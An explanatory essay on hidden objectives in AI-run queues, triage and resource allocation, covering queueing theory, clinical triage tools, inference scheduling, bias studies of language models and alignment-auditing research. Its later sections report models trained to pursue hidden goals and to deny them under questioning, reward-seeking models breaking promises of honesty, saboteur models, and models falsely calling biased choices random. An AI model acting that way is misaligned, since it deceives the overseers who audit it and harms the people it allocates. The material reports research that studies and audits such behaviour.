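# Hidden objectives in AI-controlled queues, triage and resource allocation

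## Queues, and the AI systems that now run them

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. It grew out of early twentieth-century work on telephone exchanges, and the same few concepts now describe emergency departments, data networks and the chips that run AI models. In each, cases arrive over time, a limited number of servers handle them, and a person or system chooses which case goes next. For a long time, a person or a short, fixed rule determined the order. Increasingly, software scores each case with a machine-learning model and either acts on the score or passes it to a human who does. Whoever or whatever chooses the order can pursue an undeclared goal, and the usual checks may not reveal it.

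### The vocabulary of waiting

A server is whatever does the work, such as a nurse, a hospital bed or a graphics chip. Waiting time runs from a case's arrival until its service begins, and service time runs from then until the server is free again. The allocator is the person, program or AI agent that picks the next case. Its choices mostly affect waiting time. For example, a doctor needs about as long to treat a sprained wrist whether the patient goes first or last.

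Cases differ in need level and in class. The need level is the urgency category that the operator's rule uses, such as the score from 1 to 5 that a triage nurse gives each patient on arrival. A class is a group of cases whose treatment somebody wants to compare with that of other groups, such as patients from one district or customers of one tier. Two patients can have the same need level but belong to different classes.

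The declared rule is the rule the operator says it follows for ordering or admitting cases. The simplest is first come, first served. Emergency departments typically rank patients by urgency level, then by order of arrival within each level. Overtaking happens when a later arrival goes ahead of an earlier one. It never happens with a single server that strictly follows first come, first served, but it is common in emergency departments, where most of it is intended.

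How much this matters depends on the load, ρ, the share of time the servers must work to keep up with arrivals. If the only nurse at a walk-in clinic sees 12 patients an hour and spends an average of 4.5 minutes on each, the nurse works 54 minutes of every hour, a load of 0.9. Patients still have to wait, despite the six spare minutes, because they come in bunches, some take far longer than others, and the nurse cannot save idle time at nine o'clock for the rush at eleven. In the simplest textbook model of a single server, the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the mean service time. At a load of 0.9 that is nine service times, or about 40 minutes at this clinic. At 0.95 it is nineteen, or nearly an hour and a half.

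A queue is work-conserving if no server is ever idle while someone is waiting. As long as the clinic's nurse works that way, changing the order of service shifts waiting from some patients to others but does not change the load-weighted total wait. This result is known as the conservation law.

One more result does a lot of work for anyone who wants to check a queue from outside. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the average number of people waiting (L), the average rate at which they join (λ) and their average wait (W):

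L = λW

If the clinic's waiting room has eight people in it on average and 12 join per hour, the average wait is 8/12 of an hour, or 40 minutes, and nobody has to time patients to work this out. This rule, Little's law, holds for any order of service and for each part of a queue taken separately. Suppose half the clinic's patients come from the east of the town and half from the west, six an hour each, with the same mix of need levels. If, on average, six of the eight people waiting are from the east, then the average wait is an hour for eastern patients and 20 minutes for western patients. The average for the whole clinic is still 40 minutes, just as it would be if the nurse called everyone in order of arrival.

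Little's law concerns long-run averages, so people already waiting when a shift starts, or still waiting when it ends, distort a calculation based on that shift alone. Also, λ counts only people who join the queue, so a patient whom the receptionist sends away is not counted in L, λ or W.

### Ordering, admission and pace

An allocator can hold three separate powers over a queue, and many hold more than one.

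Ordering a queue means choosing among those who wait. Software that only assigns need levels helps make this choice without touching the list, because the declared rule turns each level into a place in line.

Admission control means deciding which arrivals may join the queue or take a resource at all. Sending people to another service is gentler than turning them away, and often right, but it has the same effect on the original queue.

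A queue's pace also matters, including how fast the servers work, how many are open, and whether any stay idle while people wait. A ward that keeps its last bed empty in case of an emergency is withholding capacity, usually for a good reason. A queue with capacity held back while people wait is no longer work-conserving, and its total waiting can rise.

With any of these powers, software may either advise staff or make the decision itself. The difference can be small in practice, because advice that busy staff almost never reject has much the same effect as a decision.

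### Emergency triage

Hospitals use AI to help decide the order in which patients are seen, so far mostly as an adviser. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) revisits data from a before-and-after study by Taylor and colleagues of an AI triage tool in three emergency departments of one US health system. When a patient arrives, the tool uses their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival to estimate three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. If either of the first two risks passes a threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and the nurse can assign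 a different level.

Even so, the share of visits at level 3 fell from 48.8% in the 180 days before the tool's introduction to 39.7% in the 180 days after, while the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. This matters for waiting times because patients in the middle typically wait longest. As Levin and colleagues describe it, departments see the most urgent patients at once and commonly send the least urgent to a fast track, where treatment is quick. A nurse who moves someone from level 3 to level 4 may therefore shorten that person's wait.

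The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the study attributes 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. But length of stay includes both waiting and treatment, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. The analysis also excludes the 2.2% of visits in which the patient left before staff decided what to do with them, a group that may well include some of the people who had waited longest. Several authors work for the corporate group that sells the tool. The study is mainly about money, and by one accounting method it estimates that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million between the two periods. Nothing in the study suggests that the tool puts revenue ahead of urgency, and the tool predicts clinical outcomes. But a hospital can evidently have a large financial interest in how fast its queue moves, and that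 interest does not appear in a triage scale.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and could pool four of them, all on adults in emergency departments, to measure how well such tools identify the sickest patients. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated or needed critical care than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and the expected range in a new setting was 0.803 to 0.922. In the same four studies, conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797.

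That is a real advantage in ranking, but the evidence comes from only four studies. They date from 2018 to 2021, before large language models, which bring biases of their own, were used in triage. A high AUC also doesn't settle where a hospital should set its thresholds, and Ashour and colleagues state that it does not establish better outcomes for patients or readiness for routine use. Using assumed thresholds and rates of illness, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. In a crowded department, each false alarm puts one patient ahead of others who needed the place more. The review consistently classes these systems as support for clinicians, so here too the software has an advisory role.

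### The way in to a family doctor

England's National Health Service (NHS) is starting to use AI in admission to its queues. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* (2026), a triage tool in the NHS App for patients is to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every user of the app by April 2028. The tool asks about symptoms and adapts its questions to the answers. It then either decides where to direct the patient, which may be to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice, or passes the information to clinicians, who set the priority themselves. When it sends someone to a pharmacy, it in effect controls admission to the GP's queue, although patients can still contact the practice in the old ways.

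The evidence offered for the rollout is a trial at one practice in Sussex, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. By Little's law, that fall could come from shorter waits, fewer callers, or both. If the missing callers moved to the app, those who still phone may be waiting as long as before. Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* (2026) notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand shifted from phone to online, or whether the practice's overall workload fell.

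Smart Triage, a Rapid Health product, is a clearer case of software making the decision. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* (2026) reports that a request made in the app would previously typically go to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor would triage it within 24 hours. Now the patient describes the symptoms, is instantly triaged to a type of appointment, and books it immediately. More than 200 practices and groups of practices, covering around three million patients, use the product. Alamoudi (2026) describes AI-enabled triage as a combination of structured questions, "red-flag" pathways and machine-learning risk scores under clinician oversight. When booking is instant, that oversight has to happen either beforehand, when clinicians approve the pathways, or afterwards, when somebody reviews the bookings.

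### Requests on shared AI hardware

On the chips that serve AI models, software has all three powers and nobody approves its choices. Requests to a language model queue for a graphics processor, which works in steps that can last only thousandths of a second. At every step, a scheduler picks which requests to admit and process within a fixed memory limit, which no person could do fast enough.

The order in which an AI service handles requests can greatly affect how long they take. Li, Wang and Si (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint*, replayed recorded traffic from a commercial AI service on one Nvidia chip, at a load of about 0.95. The traffic mixed four classes: automated calls from businesses, consumer chat, long reasoning tasks and coding. Under the serving software's default scheduler, which takes requests roughly in order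 of arrival, the average request took 156 seconds from arrival to completion. Under the study's proposed rule, it took 18 seconds with the same chip, model and requests.

That rule multiplies two numbers for each request: c, the penalty for each unit of time it waits, and μ, the rate at which the chip can complete requests of its kind. The request with the highest product goes first. The average fell so far because many short requests went ahead of a few long ones, which in this traffic were mostly reasoning tasks. The study gave every request the same c, but an operator could choose different values. Doubling c for business calls would push consumer chat further back, and the scheduler would still follow its formula exactly.

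Schedulers of this kind can also hold capacity back. WAIT, which Li and colleagues tested for comparison, lets requests of the same class accumulate and then processes them together. In a separate set of runs, on business traffic, requests took an average of 12.5 seconds under a version of WAIT and 8.4 seconds under the proposed rule. Li and colleagues attribute WAIT's weaker results on real hardware to unnecessary idling. But holding capacity back can also be useful. They cite other work in which admitting every request as soon as memory is free causes the system to keep evicting requests it has already started, so it finishes less work overall. An idle chip with requests waiting is therefore not proof of anything improper.

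### Two kinds of audit

There are two ways to check an allocator. One is a per-decision audit, in which a reviewer judges decisions one at a time from the case file, the score or the stated reason. For each decision, the reviewer asks whether an honest allocator following the declared rule could have made it.

A waiting-time audit compares the distribution of waits, or of overtaking, between classes at the same need level. The auditor needs only each case's class, need level, arrival time and service start time, and does not have to read the case files.

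In the clinic with the two districts, these audits could easily disagree. Suppose the declared rule lets the nurse use some judgement among patients at the same need level. A reviewer who goes through the calls one by one finds an acceptable reason for each: one patient looked pale, another needed only a dressing changed, and a third had a child with her. Yet patients from the east wait an hour, far longer than the declared rule implies, while patients from the west wait 20 minutes.

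## What a hidden objective in an allocation rule is

The nurse in that clinic may not have meant to make patients from the east wait three times as long as patients from the west. She may have a habit she has not noticed, or the clinic's owner may have told her they want to attract more patients from the west, and the waiting times would look the same in either case.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes an allocation but is absent from the declared rule, whether or not anyone conceals it. A goal shapes the allocation if a different goal would have changed the order in which the same people were served. A nurse who dislikes some patients but calls everyone strictly by the rule has no hidden objective, because the dislike doesn't affect the order. A goal stated in the declared rule isn't hidden either. For example, a private clinic that openly sells faster appointments favours people who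 can pay, but its price list states this. Random error also doesn't count, because a receptionist who accidentally loses one form in fifty delays people without favouring anybody.

The less specific a declared rule is, the more room an allocator has to pursue a hidden objective without breaking it. For example, "by clinical priority" leaves the allocator much more discretion than "by urgency, then by order of arrival."

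### Every order of service has an objective

Any rule for ordering people, even in an honest queue, serves some purposes better than others. The purpose is explicit in the cμ rule, which Li and colleagues adapted for requests to an AI service. The standard version ranks whole classes by c, the cost of a unit of waiting, times μ, one divided by the average service time. Van Mieghem (1994) explains in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* that no other order gives a lower total cost of delay if costs grow linearly with time and some mild further assumptions hold.

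Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014), a set of course notes, writes the quantity to minimise as

J = c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + … + cₖLₖ

where each L is the average number of people from that class who are waiting. J is therefore the cost that waiting adds up to per unit of time.

Suppose each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm to a class A patient and 3 units to a class B patient, and service takes 5 minutes for A and 20 for B. The index, harm per minute of waiting divided by service time, is 1/5, or 0.20, for A and 3/20, or 0.15, for B. So A goes first, although a minute's wait harms B three times as much. With one of each waiting, serving A first makes B wait 5 minutes, which does 15 units of harm, while serving B first makes A wait 20 minutes, which does 20. With four As and one B, the total is 90 units if the As go first and 110 if B does. The rule reduces total harm, but the B patient bears 60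 of the 90 units.

A doctor told to see the most urgent patient first would take B. A hospital leaflet could describe either policy as "putting patients' needs first". The two policies produce the same order when all service times are equal, because the cμ rule then ranks classes by waiting cost alone. When all waiting costs are equal, the rule becomes shortest job first.

Even first come, first served has an objective. Van Mieghem proves that it minimises the expected cost of waiting within a class if each extra minute costs at least as much as the last and the server cannot tell in advance which jobs will be short. If every minute costs the same, the order within the class makes no difference. If the cost per minute keeps rising, no other order minimises the expected cost. First come, first served therefore suits someone who particularly wants to prevent very long waits and regards everyone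 in the line as alike.

One can also reason from a ranking back to costs, because any fixed ranking of classes is the best one for some set of costs. In the example, anyone who sets B's cost above 4 should serve B first. Costs of 5, 6 and 50 all give that same order, so the order of service narrows down the costs behind it but doesn't determine them exactly.

The rule's effect also depends on whose cost c measures. In Van Mieghem's model, c is the cost to the firm, including lost future sales and goodwill. One hospital could set c by the harm that waiting does to each patient, and another by the income it loses when a patient walks out. Both could truthfully claim to follow the cμ rule.

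When people may give up waiting, the Technion notes suggest dividing the index by the rate at which members of a class abandon the queue, which they summarise as "longest patience first". An operator might call this minimising the cost of waiting, but few of its customers would guess that it sends the people most likely to leave to the back.

### By-products of an efficiency goal

A hidden objective can be a by-product of a declared efficiency goal, an aim the operator does not disclose, or a preference a model learned in training. Someone may also conceal it, whatever its origin.

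The best-documented by-product comes from medical appointments. Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some use machine learning to predict who will miss an appointment and then book two people into the same slot. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied this practice with data from a large specialty clinic in the United States. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023). The Black patients were more likely to miss appointments, partly because they had difficulty getting time off work and paying for transport or childcare.

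The software's prediction model estimates each patient's chance of attending. Its optimiser then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. That schedule puts the patients least likely to attend into a double-booked slot or the slot just after it.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five patients and four half-hour slots. Patient *a* has the first slot, *d* and *e* share the second, *c* has the third and *b* has the fourth. The model predicts that *c*, *d* and *e*, who are Black, are less likely to attend than *a* and *b*, who are not. If *d* and *e* both come, one of them waits half an hour, and so does *c*. Patient *a* never waits, and *b* waits only if *c*, *d* and *e* all come.

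Suppose each of those three has an even chance of attending, independently of the others. Each one who attends then waits 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 3.75 for *b* and none for *a*. The people who wait all kept their appointments, and they wait because of a prediction that was wrong in their own case.

In the clinic's data, Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients, and they tried to correct this disparity. The table gives the results as Shanklin and colleagues report them. Efficiency losses are relative to the standard method.

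| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode, marital status and employment did not close the gap, because a patient's history of missed appointments still correlates with race. Changing what the optimiser minimised, while leaving the predictions alone, did work. This approach has to use patients' race, which some clinics may be reluctant to do.

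This is a hard case for the definition because the clinic can openly declare its efficiency goal, which doesn't mention race. But the goal contains an implicit weighting that few patients would notice. Someone who never arrives adds no waiting time, so the optimiser gives the possible wait of a patient with a 50% chance of attending half the weight it gives the wait of a patient who is certain to attend. In the terms of the cμ rule, patients who are less likely to attend have a lower c. If the clinic tells patients only that it schedules them efficiently, this discount is a hidden objective, and the racial gap is its effect. Publishing the discount would mean the objective was no longer hidden, but it would not shorten Black patients' waits.

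The effect may also reinforce itself. In a summary of *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggests that long waits may make patients less engaged and so lead them to miss more appointments. The model would then learn from those missed appointments as well.

### An operator's undisclosed aim

The UK Home Office used a program called the streaming tool to sort visa applications, and withdrew it in August 2020. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, which has a chapter on the tool, reports about 2.9 million visa applications in 2015/16. Little is public about how the tool worked, so it is evidence about government sorting software but not necessarily about AI.

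UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) describes a tool that rated each immigration application red, amber or green. Caseworkers had to spend more time checking red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, against 48.59% of red ones. Nationality was one of the factors in the rating, and applicants whose nationality was on a "suspect" list automatically got a red rating.

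The declared purpose was to decide how much scrutiny each application needed, and a ministerial authorisation allowed the Home Office to use nationality for that. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, went to court with the help of the legal non-profit Foxglove. They argued that the ratings also influenced the decisions themselves.

The difference in success rates is weak evidence for this, since a tool that sorted applications perfectly by merit would produce one too. The list is more troubling, because refused visas counted among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on it. Being on the list led to red ratings, and red applications failed more often, which added to the adverse events. After a few rounds, a high refusal rate might reflect weak applications or just the extra scrutiny, and no one could tell which from the rate alone.

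The Home Office case establishes that the tool used undisclosed criteria, but leaves open whether there was an undisclosed aim behind them. According to HuffPost UK, the charity alleged discrimination "by design" and called the list secret. EIN, an immigration-law information service, quotes the Chief Inspector, David Bolt, as writing that parts of the tool might be sensitive "because they involve political rather than immigration considerations". That comes close to acknowledging a goal outside the declared rule, but Bolt was describing a possibility, and the quoted passage does not name the considerations. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and dropped it before a court could rule.

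The tool's effect on waiting times is also unclear. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes campaigners who described a fast lane for people from rich white countries and a slow one for poorer people of colour. The extra checks probably slowed red cases, but the figures quoted in the dispute are for visas granted, not waiting times.

### Preferences learned in training

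A machine-learning model can also pick up a goal that nobody chose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than to detect signs of the disease. If such a model ranked a queue of X-rays from several hospitals, it could move one hospital's patients forward for no medical reason.

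Their own study is about models that come to please their grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and other copies on invented documents saying that it rewards honesty. With a late version of o3, the first group broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time and the second group 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

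These were coding tasks rather than queues, but suppose a hospital trains an allocator on the share of patients it sees within four hours. Seeing someone who has already waited five hours doesn't raise that score, so a model that pursues the score has no incentive to call that patient next. When the department is quiet and everyone is seen in time, the same model may be indistinguishable from one that follows the declared rule.

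### Concealed objectives

A concealed objective is a hidden objective that the allocator or its operator acts to keep from auditors. Leaving an objective unpublished is not enough to make it concealed. The Home Office kept its list of nationalities from applicants, but the Chief Inspector examined the tool and reported on it. It would have been concealment if the Home Office had given the inspector a different version of the tool.

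The experimental evidence on concealment comes from language models in laboratories, not from allocators. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, proposed testing auditors with a game in which one team trains a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and auditors who don't know the goal try to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents later played the same game, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%.

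Anthropic found that the keys to winning were searching the model's training data and using interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model. A hospital that rents triage software from a supplier would usually be unable to do either.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) broadened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They first trained the behaviour in, then trained the models not to admit to it. They report that, before the second step, models that had learned from example conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents about the behaviour confessed on about 51%. The more effective kind of training against confession made asking the models almost useless, cutting these rates to about 1% and 2%.

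One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles favouring a class in a queue. The model gives only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never mentions Anthropic won't see the difference. The investigating agent found it by using a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of these, like messages in the training conversations, came from supposed Anthropic researchers, and the agent saw the difference in treatment when it sent such messages back to the model. Similarly, someone testing a triage system with invented patients would detect a hidden preference only if those patients included members of the favoured class.

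Across all 56 models, an agent that could only chat named the hidden behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, that rose to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from models that had learned from documents. The improvement was modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better. Researchers planted all these behaviours, and ones that arise by themselves could be harder or easier to spot.

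Goals seem easier to catch when a model does not conceal them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. The test covered only five models, but it suggests that results from overt cases reveal little about how an audit would fare against concealment.

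### Models that output a rank directly

So far there has always been a declared rule to compare the allocation with, but some new triage models make it hard to say what that rule is.

Most automated triage first predicts something about the patient and then converts the prediction into a place in the queue. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) reports a study by Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem that compared this approach with assigning priority directly from the image. They used 112,120 chest X-rays and asked clinicians to rank the urgency of 13 lung conditions. One version of the model diagnosed the condition and looked up its priority. The other learned to assign one of four priority levels directly, so as to minimise the total cost of waiting. In a simulated radiology department, the direct version reduced that cost by more than 30%.

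Skipping the diagnosis can help. In an invented example, an X-ray shows a 70% chance of bronchitis, for which each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm, and a 30% chance of a collapsed lung, for which it does 20. A system that settles on a diagnosis first picks bronchitis and sends the patient to the back of the queue. But the expected harm per minute is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7, so the patient belongs near the front. According to Kellogg Insight, the two methods do equally well only when the diagnosis is always right.

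The direct model gives reviewers no diagnosis to check. With a diagnosis, they could ask whether it was correct, and then whether the priority followed from it. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied allows a similar check, because it uses set thresholds to turn estimated risks into triage levels. With the direct model, a reviewer may see a patient with bronchitis go ahead of one with pneumonia and have no way to tell whether the reason was sensible caution or favouritism.

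Anyone with a copy of such a model can rerun it on the same X-ray and confirm the rank, because the model is a fixed calculation. In that sense, one could call the model itself the declared rule. But the rerun confirms only that the operator used the model. If the model has learned to favour one hospital's X-rays, the rerun will favour them too.

The operator seems to have declared an objective rather than a rule. A hospital could publish the clinicians' urgency rankings and the harms of waiting, and an auditor could then check whether the queue as a whole kept those harms down. But nobody could use this information to work out by hand where a particular patient should go. A hospital that also wanted a rule could add one, such as a maximum wait for each priority level.

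The choice of inputs can also introduce a hidden objective. Kellogg Insight suggests that a bank's call centre could rank callers with no history by features such as their zip code. Even if the bank declares only that it puts urgent calls first, its model could rank callers partly by income and race, because zip codes correlate with both.

### Whether "objective" is the right word

Some would say that "hidden objective" is the wrong name for what happened at the appointment clinic, because it could have happened without anyone there intending Black patients to wait longer, and the optimiser has no intentions.

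There are good reasons to reserve the word "objective" for something more like intention. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, or the process that rewards or oversees it, and acts on its beliefs about that process. Behaving in ways that earn high reward is not enough. By a similar standard, a scheduler that does not represent race cannot have an objective about race. Intention also affects the remedy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes, where an AI system does not know it will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. For misalignment, they propose treating the system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access.

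One argument for the broader use is that "objective" is already the technical term. The clinic's optimiser has an objective function, and changing that function almost eliminated the gap while the predictions stayed the same. The function caused the longer waits, just as a prejudiced receptionist could have, and a patient in the waiting room cannot tell the difference. Requiring intention would also make the concept hard to apply to software, where the line between intended and unintended effects is already blurred. Shah and colleagues themselves stretch "knowingly" to cover a bias that a model has learned as something like an instinct.

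Using "objective" more broadly makes it too easy to look at a pattern of waits and claim to know the objective behind it, since some set of weights would justify any fixed ranking of classes. The word is safest for whatever would change the order if somebody changed it. At the appointment clinic, that is the function the optimiser minimises, including its discount for patients who may not come. The 30% gap is a consequence of that function. Calling the gap the objective would suggest looking for someone who wanted it, when the repair was to rewrite the function.

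## What language models favour when they allocate scarce resources

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often favour some people over others for reasons that aren't in any declared rule. Researchers have shown this mainly by asking models to make single choices, in simulations or on old records. A few studies have let models run a whole simulated queue or budget. None of the studies below reports a deployed agent steering a real queue toward a goal of its own.

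### Emergency patients compared in pairs

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas ran the test that comes closest to a hospital queue. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients whose conditions looked similarly severe at first. They then asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and who should have priority. Only one patient in each pair had got worse, so each question had a right answer. Before the researchers added any social or demographic details, all three models picked the right patient at rates well above chance.

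The researchers then changed one detail at a time, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description did some harm with every model and both sets of records. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

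That last result makes the others more convincing. Language models sometimes give a different answer after any small change to a prompt, but if that explained the whole effect, mentioning a patient's insurance should have done about as much harm as mentioning past visits.

The study compared patients in pairs and did not rank a full waiting room, so any estimate of the label's effect on waiting times is a guess. If a model ranked a room by comparing a labelled patient with ten similar ones, the labelled patient would drop about one place in line at the highest rate the study found. That may add only a few minutes, but a frequent visitor would face the delay at every visit.

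Stigmatising wording of a detail did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some pairs, however, differ in more than tone. One contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with active heroin injection, last use that day. A doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently, but not by giving lower priority to the one who is about to deteriorate.

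In an earlier study, language models did occasionally change a patient's triage priority because of demographic details alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that researchers in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that some prompts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

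The Mount Sinai team counted any change in the recommendation, including urgent care that a patient did not need, whereas Jarrett's team looked for changes that harmed the patient who later got worse. A model that sends one group to urgent care too often could score badly on the first measure but not on the second, even though everyone behind that group in a queue would wait longer.

Other researchers have found similar effects from details that only hint at a patient's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details in emergency records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and found discriminatory behaviour. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) varied nine cues in 30 cases written by doctors without changing the clinical facts.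 Dividing the decision among several agents may not help. In Arslan's simulation for *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), clinically identical patients got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine.

### The price of a missed emergency

A model can treat every class alike and still introduce an undeclared preference, because triage always involves weighing one kind of error against another. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, which is for doctors, tends to err towards caution. It contrasts this with an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

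An assistant may miss emergencies because it underestimates the risk, or because it recognises the risk but requires a high probability before sending anyone to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these causes by asking a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. Comparing the answers gives the probability above which the model sends patients to hospital.

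The threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. Let M be the harm of missing an emergency and U the harm of an unnecessary referral. At probability p, referring is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)U. If the model starts referring at a threshold t, it therefore behaves as though

M/U = (1 − t)/t

A threshold of 10% implies that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, while a threshold of 50% implies that they are equally bad. A hospital could adopt the second policy simply by installing a model that uses that threshold, even though few hospitals would announce such a policy.

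### Forced choices between lives

*KillBench* (2026), a benchmark from the AI safety company White Circle, tests whether models favour some kinds of people over others. Each test presents four people who are identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone, and the model must pick one to kill or to save. A model with no preference would pick each about 25% of the time. White Circle ran more than 1.35 million experiments with 15 models, 20 scenarios and six languages, and every model's selection rates differed from 25% by a statistically significant margin.

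In one scenario, White Circle's *Factory Robot*, an industrial robot can push only three of four workers clear of an explosion. Russian workers died about 34% of the time, 36% more often than the 25% expected under an even split. Nigerian workers were the least likely to die. Some preferences in the wider benchmark are hard to explain. For example, models targeted people with no phone far more often than owners of any brand of phone.

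The answer format made a large difference. Software that feeds a model's answer into another program usually requires a fixed format. In the rescue scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 refused to choose 99% of the time when it could answer freely and 0% of the time in the fixed format. GPT-5.4's refusal rate fell from 13% to 0%, but Mistral Large's rose from 4% to 25%. The preferences also became stronger in the fixed format. A hospital that saw a model refuse in a chat window could be wrong to expect the installed system to refuse too.

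Models also often described their choices as random. Someone who read a single explanation would have had no reason to doubt it, but over hundreds of runs these models picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time.

An allocator in a real queue usually has other information to use, so these preferences might only break ties. But a five-level triage scale produces many ties, and when the declared rule is vague, the model decides how to break them.

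Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to put numbers on such preferences. They gave models pairs of outcomes and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, then swapped the order and asked again. From many such answers, they estimated how much utility a model assigns to each outcome. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

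Here N is the number of lives, a is how quickly utility rises with that number, and b is the starting level for that country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives that give equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. In terms of the cμ rule, an allocator that acted on this rate would give a Japanese patient a far higher c than an American with the same illness.

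An exchange rate as large as ten to one can mean that a model's choices strongly favour one country, or that they depend only slightly on how many people live. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference in b of 0.23, the exchange rate is about 10 when a is 0.1 and about 3 when a is 0.2.

### How stable the preferences are

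Mazeika and colleagues argue that these answers are too consistent to be noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When the researchers asked open but still hypothetical questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, though well short of always.

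The studies partly agree. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and White Circle found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were slightly more likely to target Americans than Chinese people.

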